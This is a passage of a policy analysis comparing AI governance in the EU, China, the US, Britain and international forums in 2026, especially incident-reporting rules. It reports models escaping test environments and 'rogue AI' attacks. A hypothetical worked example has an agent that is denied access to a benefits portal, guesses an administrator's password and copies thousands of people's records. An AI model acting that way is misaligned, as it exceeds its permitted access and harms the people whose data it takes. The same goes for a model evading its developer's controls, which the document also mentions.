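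The administration made a more public agreement three weeks later, on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the Seoul commitments, did not sign. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the official name for all artificial intelligence, including quite ordinary software.

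The accord is two pages long. As reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
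- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. This was a response to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed, in which models escaped their test environments.

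The accord has no penalties and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

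The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls the auditors will check. Even so, if the companies keep to the timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois can require any.

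Self-policing has some advantages over a statute. Companies can revise their controls as models change, and the accord covers work inside the laboratory, where the EU's authority is uncertain. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that dismisses its auditor after a bad report risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

### The United Kingdom

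Britain has no AI statute, so it has no legal category of frontier developer. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data, Ofcom with online content, the Financial Conduct Authority with banks and the medicines regulator with medical devices. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in government it has put international principles ahead of a bill.

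A developer does not need permission to release a model in Britain and has no general duty to test it for catastrophic risks. It may give AISI access before release, and the largest developers often do, but no law entitles AISI to see a model, delay its release or make the developer fix a fault. A developer that expects a bad result can refuse access, and AISI has little leverage except its expertise and the possible damage to the developer's reputation.

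Once people are using a model, companies can face large fines under UK laws that are not specific to AI. The Information Commissioner can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious misuse of personal data. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of women and children.

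That case shows both the strength and the limits of the British approach. Ofcom could act because the images appeared on a social network, which the Online Safety Act covers. If a model gave a terrorist useful advice on growing a pathogen, the police could prosecute the terrorist, but no regulator is responsible for assessing whether the developer should have released the model. Britain has one of the best public laboratories for finding such dangers, but it has no legal means of acting directly on the findings.

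### Where the aims overlap

Testing is the most widely shared aim. The EU requires it for the most powerful models, the American states require large developers to explain and report how they test, China makes it a condition of launching a public service, and Britain offers to test companies' models for them. European and American tests look mainly for abilities that could cause mass harm, while Chinese assessments look mainly at whether answers are lawful and politically acceptable. Passing a Chinese assessment therefore gives EU regulators almost no information about a model's biological weapons risk.

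Disclosure is another common aim, but the audiences differ. American states require developers to publish most documents on a public website, while the EU's AI Office receives detailed reports in confidence. In China, developers submit the assessment to the CAC and label AI-generated content for users. The EU also requires marks on AI-generated content, so labelling is one of the few duties that Chinese and European law describe in similar terms.

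Every government also wants AI to be secure. The EU and the three states expect developers to protect model weights, and the White House wants models that do not break into other people's computers. China's Cybersecurity Law covers networks and data more broadly, but Chinese laboratories have the same commercial reasons to prevent theft as American ones. Security is probably the easiest aim for rivals to share because it does not require them to accept each other's political values.

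China's rules require chatbots to support the state's values, and no Western government could adopt that requirement without abandoning its protection of free speech. Western governments also differ on fundamental rights. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and its delayed high-risk rules protect job applicants and borrowers from unfair decisions. The three American laws do not address discrimination, while Britain protects people against it through general equality and data laws.

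The maximum penalties also differ widely. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, or 3% of that revenue. New York could seek at most $3 million for a repeated violation, or 0.015%.

| | Who is covered | Before release | After release | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for systemic risk | Incident reports, continued risk control | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
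| China | Public generative AI services | Security assessment and registration | Labels, removal of illegal content | CAC and other ministries | Fines under other laws; suspension |
| Three US states | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency report | Incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | State attorneys general | $1 million in California; up to $3 million elsewhere |
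| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls during training | Internal and outside audits, board oversight | Nobody | None |
| UK | Nobody as a frontier developer | Voluntary testing by AISI | General law on data, online safety and products | Existing regulators | Up to 10% of revenue under the Online Safety Act |

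## Where parallel rules support or weaken each other

Suppose a large developer serves all four markets. One of its AI agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, is collecting statistics for a customer when a government benefits portal refuses it access. The agent guesses an administrator's password and copies several thousand people's records. The developer discovers this at 9 am on Monday 1 February 2027. Nobody is injured, and the portal still works. Whether the developer has to tell anyone depends on what each jurisdiction counts as an incident.

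| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline in this example | Does the break-in count? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity measures | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Monday, 1 pm or 10 am | Only if it involves a network in China | Cyberspace authorities or the sector's regulator, and sometimes the police |
| New York | 72 hours | Thursday 4 February, 9 am | Probably not | Department of Financial Services |
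| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a cyberattack | Saturday 6 February | Yes, if the breach is serious | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California | 15 days | Tuesday 16 February | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services |
| UK | None for AI incidents | None | Only under general laws, such as data protection | Depends on the law |

### What starts each clock

According to the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In both states, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

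The two states define a critical safety incident in the same words, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) confirms. The term covers four events:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

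The break-in is none of the first three. It could be the fourth only if the agent also hid its actions from the developer's monitoring and that deception pointed to a catastrophe. Otherwise, the strictest AI-specific deadline in the example never starts. If the agent had instead shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the developer would probably have had to report to both states.

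The EU's Code of Practice covers more. artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces its deadlines, which depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

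The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines bind only companies that signed the safety chapter. A company that did not sign, such as Meta, must report "without undue delay", a standard that is easier to dispute.

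China's incident reporting deadlines are the shortest, but they do not target AI. They come from cybersecurity measures that took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover foreign companies that run networks in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025). Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) explains that operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident and other network operators have four.

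The operator of the network involved has to report the incident, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. If the portal is Chinese, its operator has to report the break-in. The developer has to report only if the incident also involves a network it runs in China.

Lawyers disagree about how serious a cybersecurity incident must be for China's reporting deadlines to apply. Mayer Brown and Zhong Lun apply the deadlines to "relatively major" incidents and above, such as a leak of more than a million people's data. On that reading, a leak of several thousand records might not trigger them. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* finds that the deadlines technically apply to incidents of any severity.

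British law does not require the developer to report an AI incident. If the portal holds personal data in Britain, the organisation responsible for the data may have 72 hours to notify the Information Commissioner. According to the UK government's *Incident reporting*, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also require regulated organisations, such as essential services, to send a short notice within 24 hours and a fuller report after 72. This requirement would not apply to AI developers as such.

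Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government was considering how organisations should identify and report "near misses" involving AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also said it was looking at how to share lessons from AI incidents. A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, with the details to follow in regulations. Elle Smith criticised the proposal, warning that it would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

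The bill was still in Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Compliancehub.wiki (2026) estimates that its main duties may not take effect until around 2028, so they are unlikely to apply to the break-in.

### What the strictest clock can and cannot do

When an incident must be reported in New York, the 72-hour deadline can help regulators elsewhere. The developer must establish the basic facts within that time, and can then send them to California and Brussels with little extra work. A company can also design one internal procedure around the shortest deadline and use it everywhere.

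Banks already follow parallel rules on incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Recent developments in UK and EU cybersecurity laws* describes how one incident can start several reporting deadlines: 24 hours for British financial regulators, four hours for payment services, 72 hours for personal data and a separate EU deadline. The British definition of an operational incident now matches the EU's, so the rules are interoperable despite the different deadlines, and a bank can use much of the same assessment for both.

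A fast report to one government does not automatically reach the others. New York may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a term its law does not define. California may share them with its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but its law does not mention foreign governments. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the proposed British rules would limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. China is outside all these arrangements, so governments would need an incident channel to fill that gap.

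The public will learn even less. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a public records request, and that even legislators may receive redacted versions. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report embarrassing details, but makes it harder for outside researchers to learn from a failure.

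A short deadline is also useless until the developer notices the incident. A developer that discovers February's break-in in June can report it in June and still be on time. An early report may be wrong about the cause, which is why the EU asks for updates.

Other governments may set wider definitions. In September 2026 Australia proposed national rules that could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). If Australia or Britain requires companies to report harmless break-ins and near misses, the evidence could help everyone, but only if those governments share it.

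### The Brussels Effect

EU rules can spread without any agreement between governments. Anu Bradford, who named this the Brussels Effect, says it happens when companies apply EU rules worldwide or other governments copy them. Companies are more likely to apply them worldwide when a separate European version of a product would cost more than following the EU's rules everywhere. For example, Apple put USB-C charging ports on iPhones worldwide in 2023 because of an EU law.

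EU rules on testing and security are likely to have more effect outside Europe than EU rules on how companies offer their products. A company normally trains one frontier model for the whole world, so the tests and security measures it adopts for Europe also protect people elsewhere. But it can easily switch features on or off by country, so the product changes it makes for Europe need not reach users elsewhere.

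Some evidence supports the first kind of spread. Chatham House notes that most major AI companies have accepted the EU's Code. When the Code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape global expectations for frontier AI. That was a prediction, and signing the Code doesn't show that a company behaves differently outside Europe.

Evidence that governments are copying the EU is mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk systems. Canada's proposed AI law also covered high-impact systems but died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU have instead avoided binding rules or sought closer ties with the United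 States or China, partly because they want investment.

Companies were writing safety frameworks before the EU required any, so the spread of these frameworks doesn't seem to be an example of the Brussels Effect. The laws in California and New York describe the frameworks as an existing practice among major developers. The EU still matters because it can fine a company far more than either state can.

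### One framework for several laws

A developer can use most of the same safety framework in the EU, California and New York, because the rules call for similar content. METR (2025) published a template that marks the parts derived from the EU's Code or the AI Act, so a company can see which passages it needs for the EU.

The framework still needs some additions for each jurisdiction, such as the states' requirements on internal use. The Code is more detailed about responsibility inside the company. Under the Code, for example, a board committee should oversee risk, and a senior manager who does not also run research or product development should monitor it.

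The states want the framework published, while the EU asks for a public summary only where this helps manage the risks. A company can therefore write one document, send it to the EU and publish an edited version.

California and New York can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Neither state's law allows this for reports to the EU or another state. If the federal government adopted an equivalent rule, developers could follow one standard for both states without Congress having to preempt their laws.

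State laws can also protect each other politically. When New York's bill was awaiting the governor's signature in 2025, MultiState (2025) argued that similar laws in two large states would be harder for the federal government to preempt. No court has tested this argument. New York later copied most of California's definitions but kept its own shorter deadline, so *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) still describes New York's law as a unique state standard. But a developer that meets New York's deadline will normally meet California's too, so the difference matters less than that description suggests.

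### Shared technical standards

Technical standards can connect legal systems that have little else in common. In 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and correct mistakes. China adopted it as a national standard in 2024, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. American and Chinese companies can therefore show customers that they meet the same standard, even though their governments recognise few of each other's rules.

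But the standard covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. It also deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act concerns risks to people. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are therefore writing their own standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU has approved one of these, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards were late, which the Commission gave as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

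In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, along with tables that match its terms to those in other standards. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, following the framework can help a company defend itself against accusations of breaking the state's AI rules. But politics can change a common reference, as in 2025, when the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

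There are also more standards than any company could follow. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to more than 1,400 AI-related standards and says companies are unsure which to use. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but small companies would probably benefit more because they have fewer lawyers.

### Moving away from the rules

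Regulatory arbitrage has already happened with self-driving cars. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had no testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require one. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there. Moving the programme had put it beyond California's supervision, though a California permit might not have prevented the crash.

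Arbitrage has also been documented in frontier AI, though it involved export controls, not safety laws. Chinese developers that could not buy the best American chips rented computing power in other countries. The US is trying to stop this with new restrictions on overseas data centres, which show how arbitrage can lead a government to extend its rules abroad.

So far there are only threats and predictions that frontier developers will move to avoid safety laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Moving an office would achieve little, because the EU's rules apply to anyone selling there, and New York's apply to models that run even partly in the state. An easier way to avoid the AI Act is to keep a model inside the company, where it is unclear how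 far the Act applies.

However, companies have withheld products. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. These models work with images as well as text. Two months later it published the weights of two of them under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The dispute was mainly about whether Meta could train on Europeans' data, not about the AI Act.

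Europe lost some of the benefits of those models but was not fully protected from their risks. A European start-up could not legally build on them, but a criminal outside Europe could still download the weights and use them against Europeans. Withholding a model can also pressure regulators, because their own citizens miss out.

### American pressure on European rules

The United States has opposed EU digital rules through trade policy as well as diplomacy. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign regulations that harmed American technology companies. In April Bloomberg reported that the US government had written to the European Commission to oppose the draft AI Code. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital rules he considered discriminatory.

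It is hard to tell how much American pressure has changed EU law. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 despite the American letter. The EU later delayed its high-risk rules, and fear of an American backlash may have contributed. But European companies also wanted the delay, and the EU kept the August 2026 date for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Those rules affect the leading American developers most directly, so they would have been the obvious ones to postpone if American pressure had been the main cause.

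Pressure could still weaken enforcement in ways that are difficult to see, because the AI Office can accept a smaller fine or choose not to open an investigation. Chatham House considers the Code vulnerable because it is not binding, so a company could withdraw with its government's support. This is a prediction, and the AI Office has had its main powers for only four months.

### Conflicting secrecy duties

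A developer may have to give one government information that another wants to keep secret. Under the EU Code, companies may redact from an incident report only what other EU law requires them to. Suppose the agent in February's break-in had used an unknown software flaw instead of guessing a password, and the US government had classified the details. The developer would have promised the EU an account of what happened, but US law could forbid it to give one. There is no public record of such a conflict involving a frontier model.

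For more than a decade, Chinese authorities cited national secrecy laws to stop American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could lose their listings if the inspections remained blocked. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and by December the American inspectors said they had complete access.

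The agreement between the US and China suggests that rivals can settle a conflict over secrecy when both have a lot to lose. A similar agreement on AI may be harder to reach, because Chinese companies wanted access to American investors, whereas leading AI developers can manage without customers in the other country.

### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models limit what any national rule can do. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record. Companies like the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

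American safety laws may not cover these models. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common estimate of training compute multiplies these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. California's threshold is about 30 times as high, and the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is about three times as high. Newer Chinese models may be larger, but a model can be useful to businesses and hackers without reaching either threshold.

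Even a model above the threshold would be hard to regulate. New York could sue a Chinese developer whose large model runs on a server in the state, but might be unable to collect the penalty if the company has no offices or money in the United States. Airbnb earns far more than $500 million a year, but using or adjusting someone else's model does not make it a frontier developer unless the model's total training passes 10²⁶ operations.

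Suppose the agent in the worked example runs on a Chinese model that an American company has downloaded. The Chinese developer has no record of what the agent did and might never hear about the break-in. If the model is below the thresholds, neither state's AI law requires anyone to report it, even if a patient dies. General laws on data and computer crime would still apply to the American company.

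The House chairs therefore focused on users. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A ban could work for federal contractors because the government can check their software and cancel their contracts, but it would do little about a hacker who already has a copy of a model.

The report is evidence that countries need some common rules for open-weight models, since one country's decision to publish weights affects all the others. Supporters of deregulation could also cite it as proof that American rules drive customers to Chinese competitors, but that case is weaker because the reasons The Record lists are price, customisation and quality, not regulation.

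### The case for different rules

When governments adopt the same rule, they also adopt its mistakes. New York's original RAISE Act covered theft of model weights and some autonomous behaviour by models even if nobody was hurt, as long as the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York lost much of that coverage when it adopted California's definition of an incident in 2026. Developers gained a common definition, but both states gave up the chance to learn about many thefts and break-ins.

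Differences between countries' rules can limit how far a mistake spreads. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and dozens of countries allowed it. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were in the United States. A single world regulator might have shared Kelsey's doubts, but it might also have approved the drug everywhere.

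Faveri and colleagues write that copying an existing AI rule makes compliance simpler but also entrenches that rule, whereas writing a new one adds complexity but may improve on it. CERRE says that when a few powerful companies influence one another, research may follow the ideas of one narrow group. Governments could likewise end up following one narrow group's ideas if they all rely on the same experts and company frameworks.

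Different laws do not automatically produce useful experiments, however. New York and California will soon have the same definition of an incident but different reporting deadlines. Comparing the two states would be a poor test of whether a shorter deadline works, because the same companies report to both, and New York's deadline will affect how quickly they investigate incidents for California too. Researchers will learn more by comparing what the two agencies do with the reports.

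Different national rules also protect people only if the harm stays mostly in the country with the weak rule. Americans avoided thalidomide because the FDA could keep it out of pharmacies. No regulator can keep out a dangerous open-weight model or an agent that attacks computers from abroad. Governments have good reasons to experiment with audits, penalties and rules for AI in hiring, where the effects are mostly local. They have less reason to define a serious incident differently, because an incident that one country ignores may be the only warning available to the others.

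## Competing international forums, February to September 2026

Governments discussed AI in at least six international forums between February and September 2026, but none placed a binding duty on frontier developers. The United States and China each gathered a group of partners. In September they endorsed the same principles, although they disagreed about whether countries should coordinate their rules at all.

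India hosted the first of these meetings, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that JD Vance had tried to move the discussion from safety to opportunity in Paris a year earlier. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He objected to centralised control by international bodies such as the UN.

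The United States still accepted some agreements. Over the next seven months it signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries, expanded a group that works on supply chains and persuaded the whole G20 to accept its principles. All of these left each government free to write its own rules.

### Two new bodies at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly had already set up one body to assess evidence about AI and another where governments could discuss AI. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

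The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. The panel also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. By November, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months. An annual report can therefore go out of date quickly, though the panel also plans shorter briefs on particular subjects.

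The panel acknowledges that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The co-chairs still declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. Bengio's other report also leaves policy to governments.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in the same city on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN member states were invited, along with companies, researchers and campaigners, and more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority helps to explain why offers of training and technology attracted so many of them later that month.

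The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues also report that, in a private discussion two weeks later, some AI policy experts saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the debate too abstract. The Dialogue may have little time to improve, because the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

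### China's new organisation

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July.

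WAICO had 37 members by early August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 16 in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the largest. Ten of the 29 founders were African, although some experts in the July discussion said WAICO had few African participants. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all the founders as countries of the Global South, but they included Belarus and Serbia.

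Any state may join, but no Western country had done so. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India also stayed out, which left a large gap in an organisation that wants to speak for developing countries.

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. SESEC describes three priorities:

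- building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and developing open-source AI together;
- supporting the UN's work on AI and sustainable development.

SESEC's account of the agreement includes no power to inspect laboratories, approve models or punish members. So although WAICO is formally a treaty organisation, its known work is closer to that of a development programme than a regulator. Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

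WAICO's relationship with the UN is ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying in a speech that "every nation needs a seat at the table". China can present WAICO as help for the UN while keeping the headquarters, and probably much of the influence, in Shanghai.

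Experts disagree about how much WAICO will affect AI rules. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that it can matter without replacing any other forum. He says that if it trains officials and brings governments together often enough, its members may come to see China's state-centred approach as normal and promote it elsewhere. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, the Slovak Asia-research institute that published the paper, sees WAICO mostly as a new framework for projects that China already ran with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through cheap models and infrastructure than through documents.

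More evidence supports Blablová's view so far, because Chinese models already have many foreign users and WAICO has barely started. That view also implies that China's influence depends on its companies continuing to publish their models. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download their models' weights. If China restricted downloads, WAICO would have less to offer. Blablová also points out that better testing through WAICO could protect people in many countries, because studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones.

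### Pax Silica

The main American group, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains instead of safety. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make participants' supplies more secure, with a non-binding declaration on semiconductors, AI and rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need. A country can join without testing a model or adopting any rule for frontier developers.

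At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten more partners joined, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

Pax Silica has one practical project, a platform that will verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals so that shipments can clear customs faster. The State Department plans to fund the platform, which will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities and may later extend to other members. In July the department offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three agreements. A reliable record of where advanced chips go could one day help governments verify limits on AI development, but the platform is meant to speed up trade.

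Several experts in the July discussion wondered what members would gain, since Pax Silica had no public plan and little money for its ambitions. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American models. Membership of a supply-chain group is less useful if its leader can cut off access to models without warning. In June the US government temporarily barred foreigners, including those from close European allies, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

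Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, so a country can belong to both. Most countries, however, have joined one or neither. JNS's *Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?*, which is hostile to WAICO, notes that India signed up to the American framework in February. Some of the experts feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make AI governance look like a choice between two blocs.

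### One text and two views of coordination

The United States and China both agreed to a common text at the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. American officials hosted the group's technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. The hosts presented the United States as a model for other countries and contrasted its lighter rules with the EU's, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). The ministers agreed on a joint statement and the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026).

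The principles cover a technology's whole life, from public research funding to widespread use. They do not mention AI by name. On regulation, governments aim to:

- apply the existing rules of each sector where appropriate;
- focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address;
- write new rules to fill gaps instead of duplicating protections;
- consider what society loses when people adopt a technology late or not at all.

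If a hospital buys an AI system that reads X-rays, the medical regulator should normally apply its existing rules, because it already knows how to assess diagnostic equipment. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Kratsios gave drone delivery as an example of a problem that needed new rules, because lawmakers had not expected large fleets of delivery drones when they wrote existing aviation law.

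No traditional regulator is responsible for a frontier model that hides its behaviour from its developer, since the model is neither a medical device nor a bank. The EU can therefore say that its rules for models with systemic risk address a novel problem, and California can say the same about SB 53. Britain's reliance on existing regulators fits the principles even better, but it leaves such models without a responsible regulator. Under the principles, nobody is assigned to decide which problems are novel, so each government can keep its existing laws.

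Early reports made the principles sound more restrictive than they are in the final text. Rozen (2026) quoted Kratsios's prepared remarks, under which countries would "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, but the final text uses the softer "focus". The Star reported that, under the principles, countries should avoid creating new AI regulators, but the published text has no such line. The principles are non-binding, and G20 leaders are due to consider them at a summit in Florida in December.

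Kratsios said that countries adopting the principles were only recognising common goals, not harmonising their legal systems or standardising their regulators, according to *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026), a report for Turkey's Anadolu Agency.

China argued for almost the opposite at the same meeting. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, repeated Xi's call for countries to align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Jiang wanted this to lead to a global governance framework with broad support, and the UN to be the main channel for setting standards.

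Yet Kratsios told reporters that China had signed the principles, according to Rozen and Whittington of Reuters, and The Star confirms that all G20 members backed them. The United States and China could both accept the text because it calls on members "to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" while allowing international discussions. The United States can take this as a rejection of global rules. China also defends national sovereignty over technology, and the text does not stop it from pursuing common standards at the UN.

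The joint G20 statement avoids the dispute in a similar way. It praises open and transparent standards but gives the UN no leading role in writing them. It also affirms that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their needs, a view closer to Washington's than to Jiang's. The meeting was a narrow diplomatic success because two competitors agreed on a text that each could interpret in its own way, but it did little to coordinate their rules.

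The EU signed too, but Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, wanted more. In an interview after the meeting, she said recent attacks by rogue AI models showed that governments needed to prepare for such risks together. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had told reporters in Chapel Hill that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm and leave companies responsible for safety. The attacks had already happened, which weakens that argument.

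### Countries outside the four

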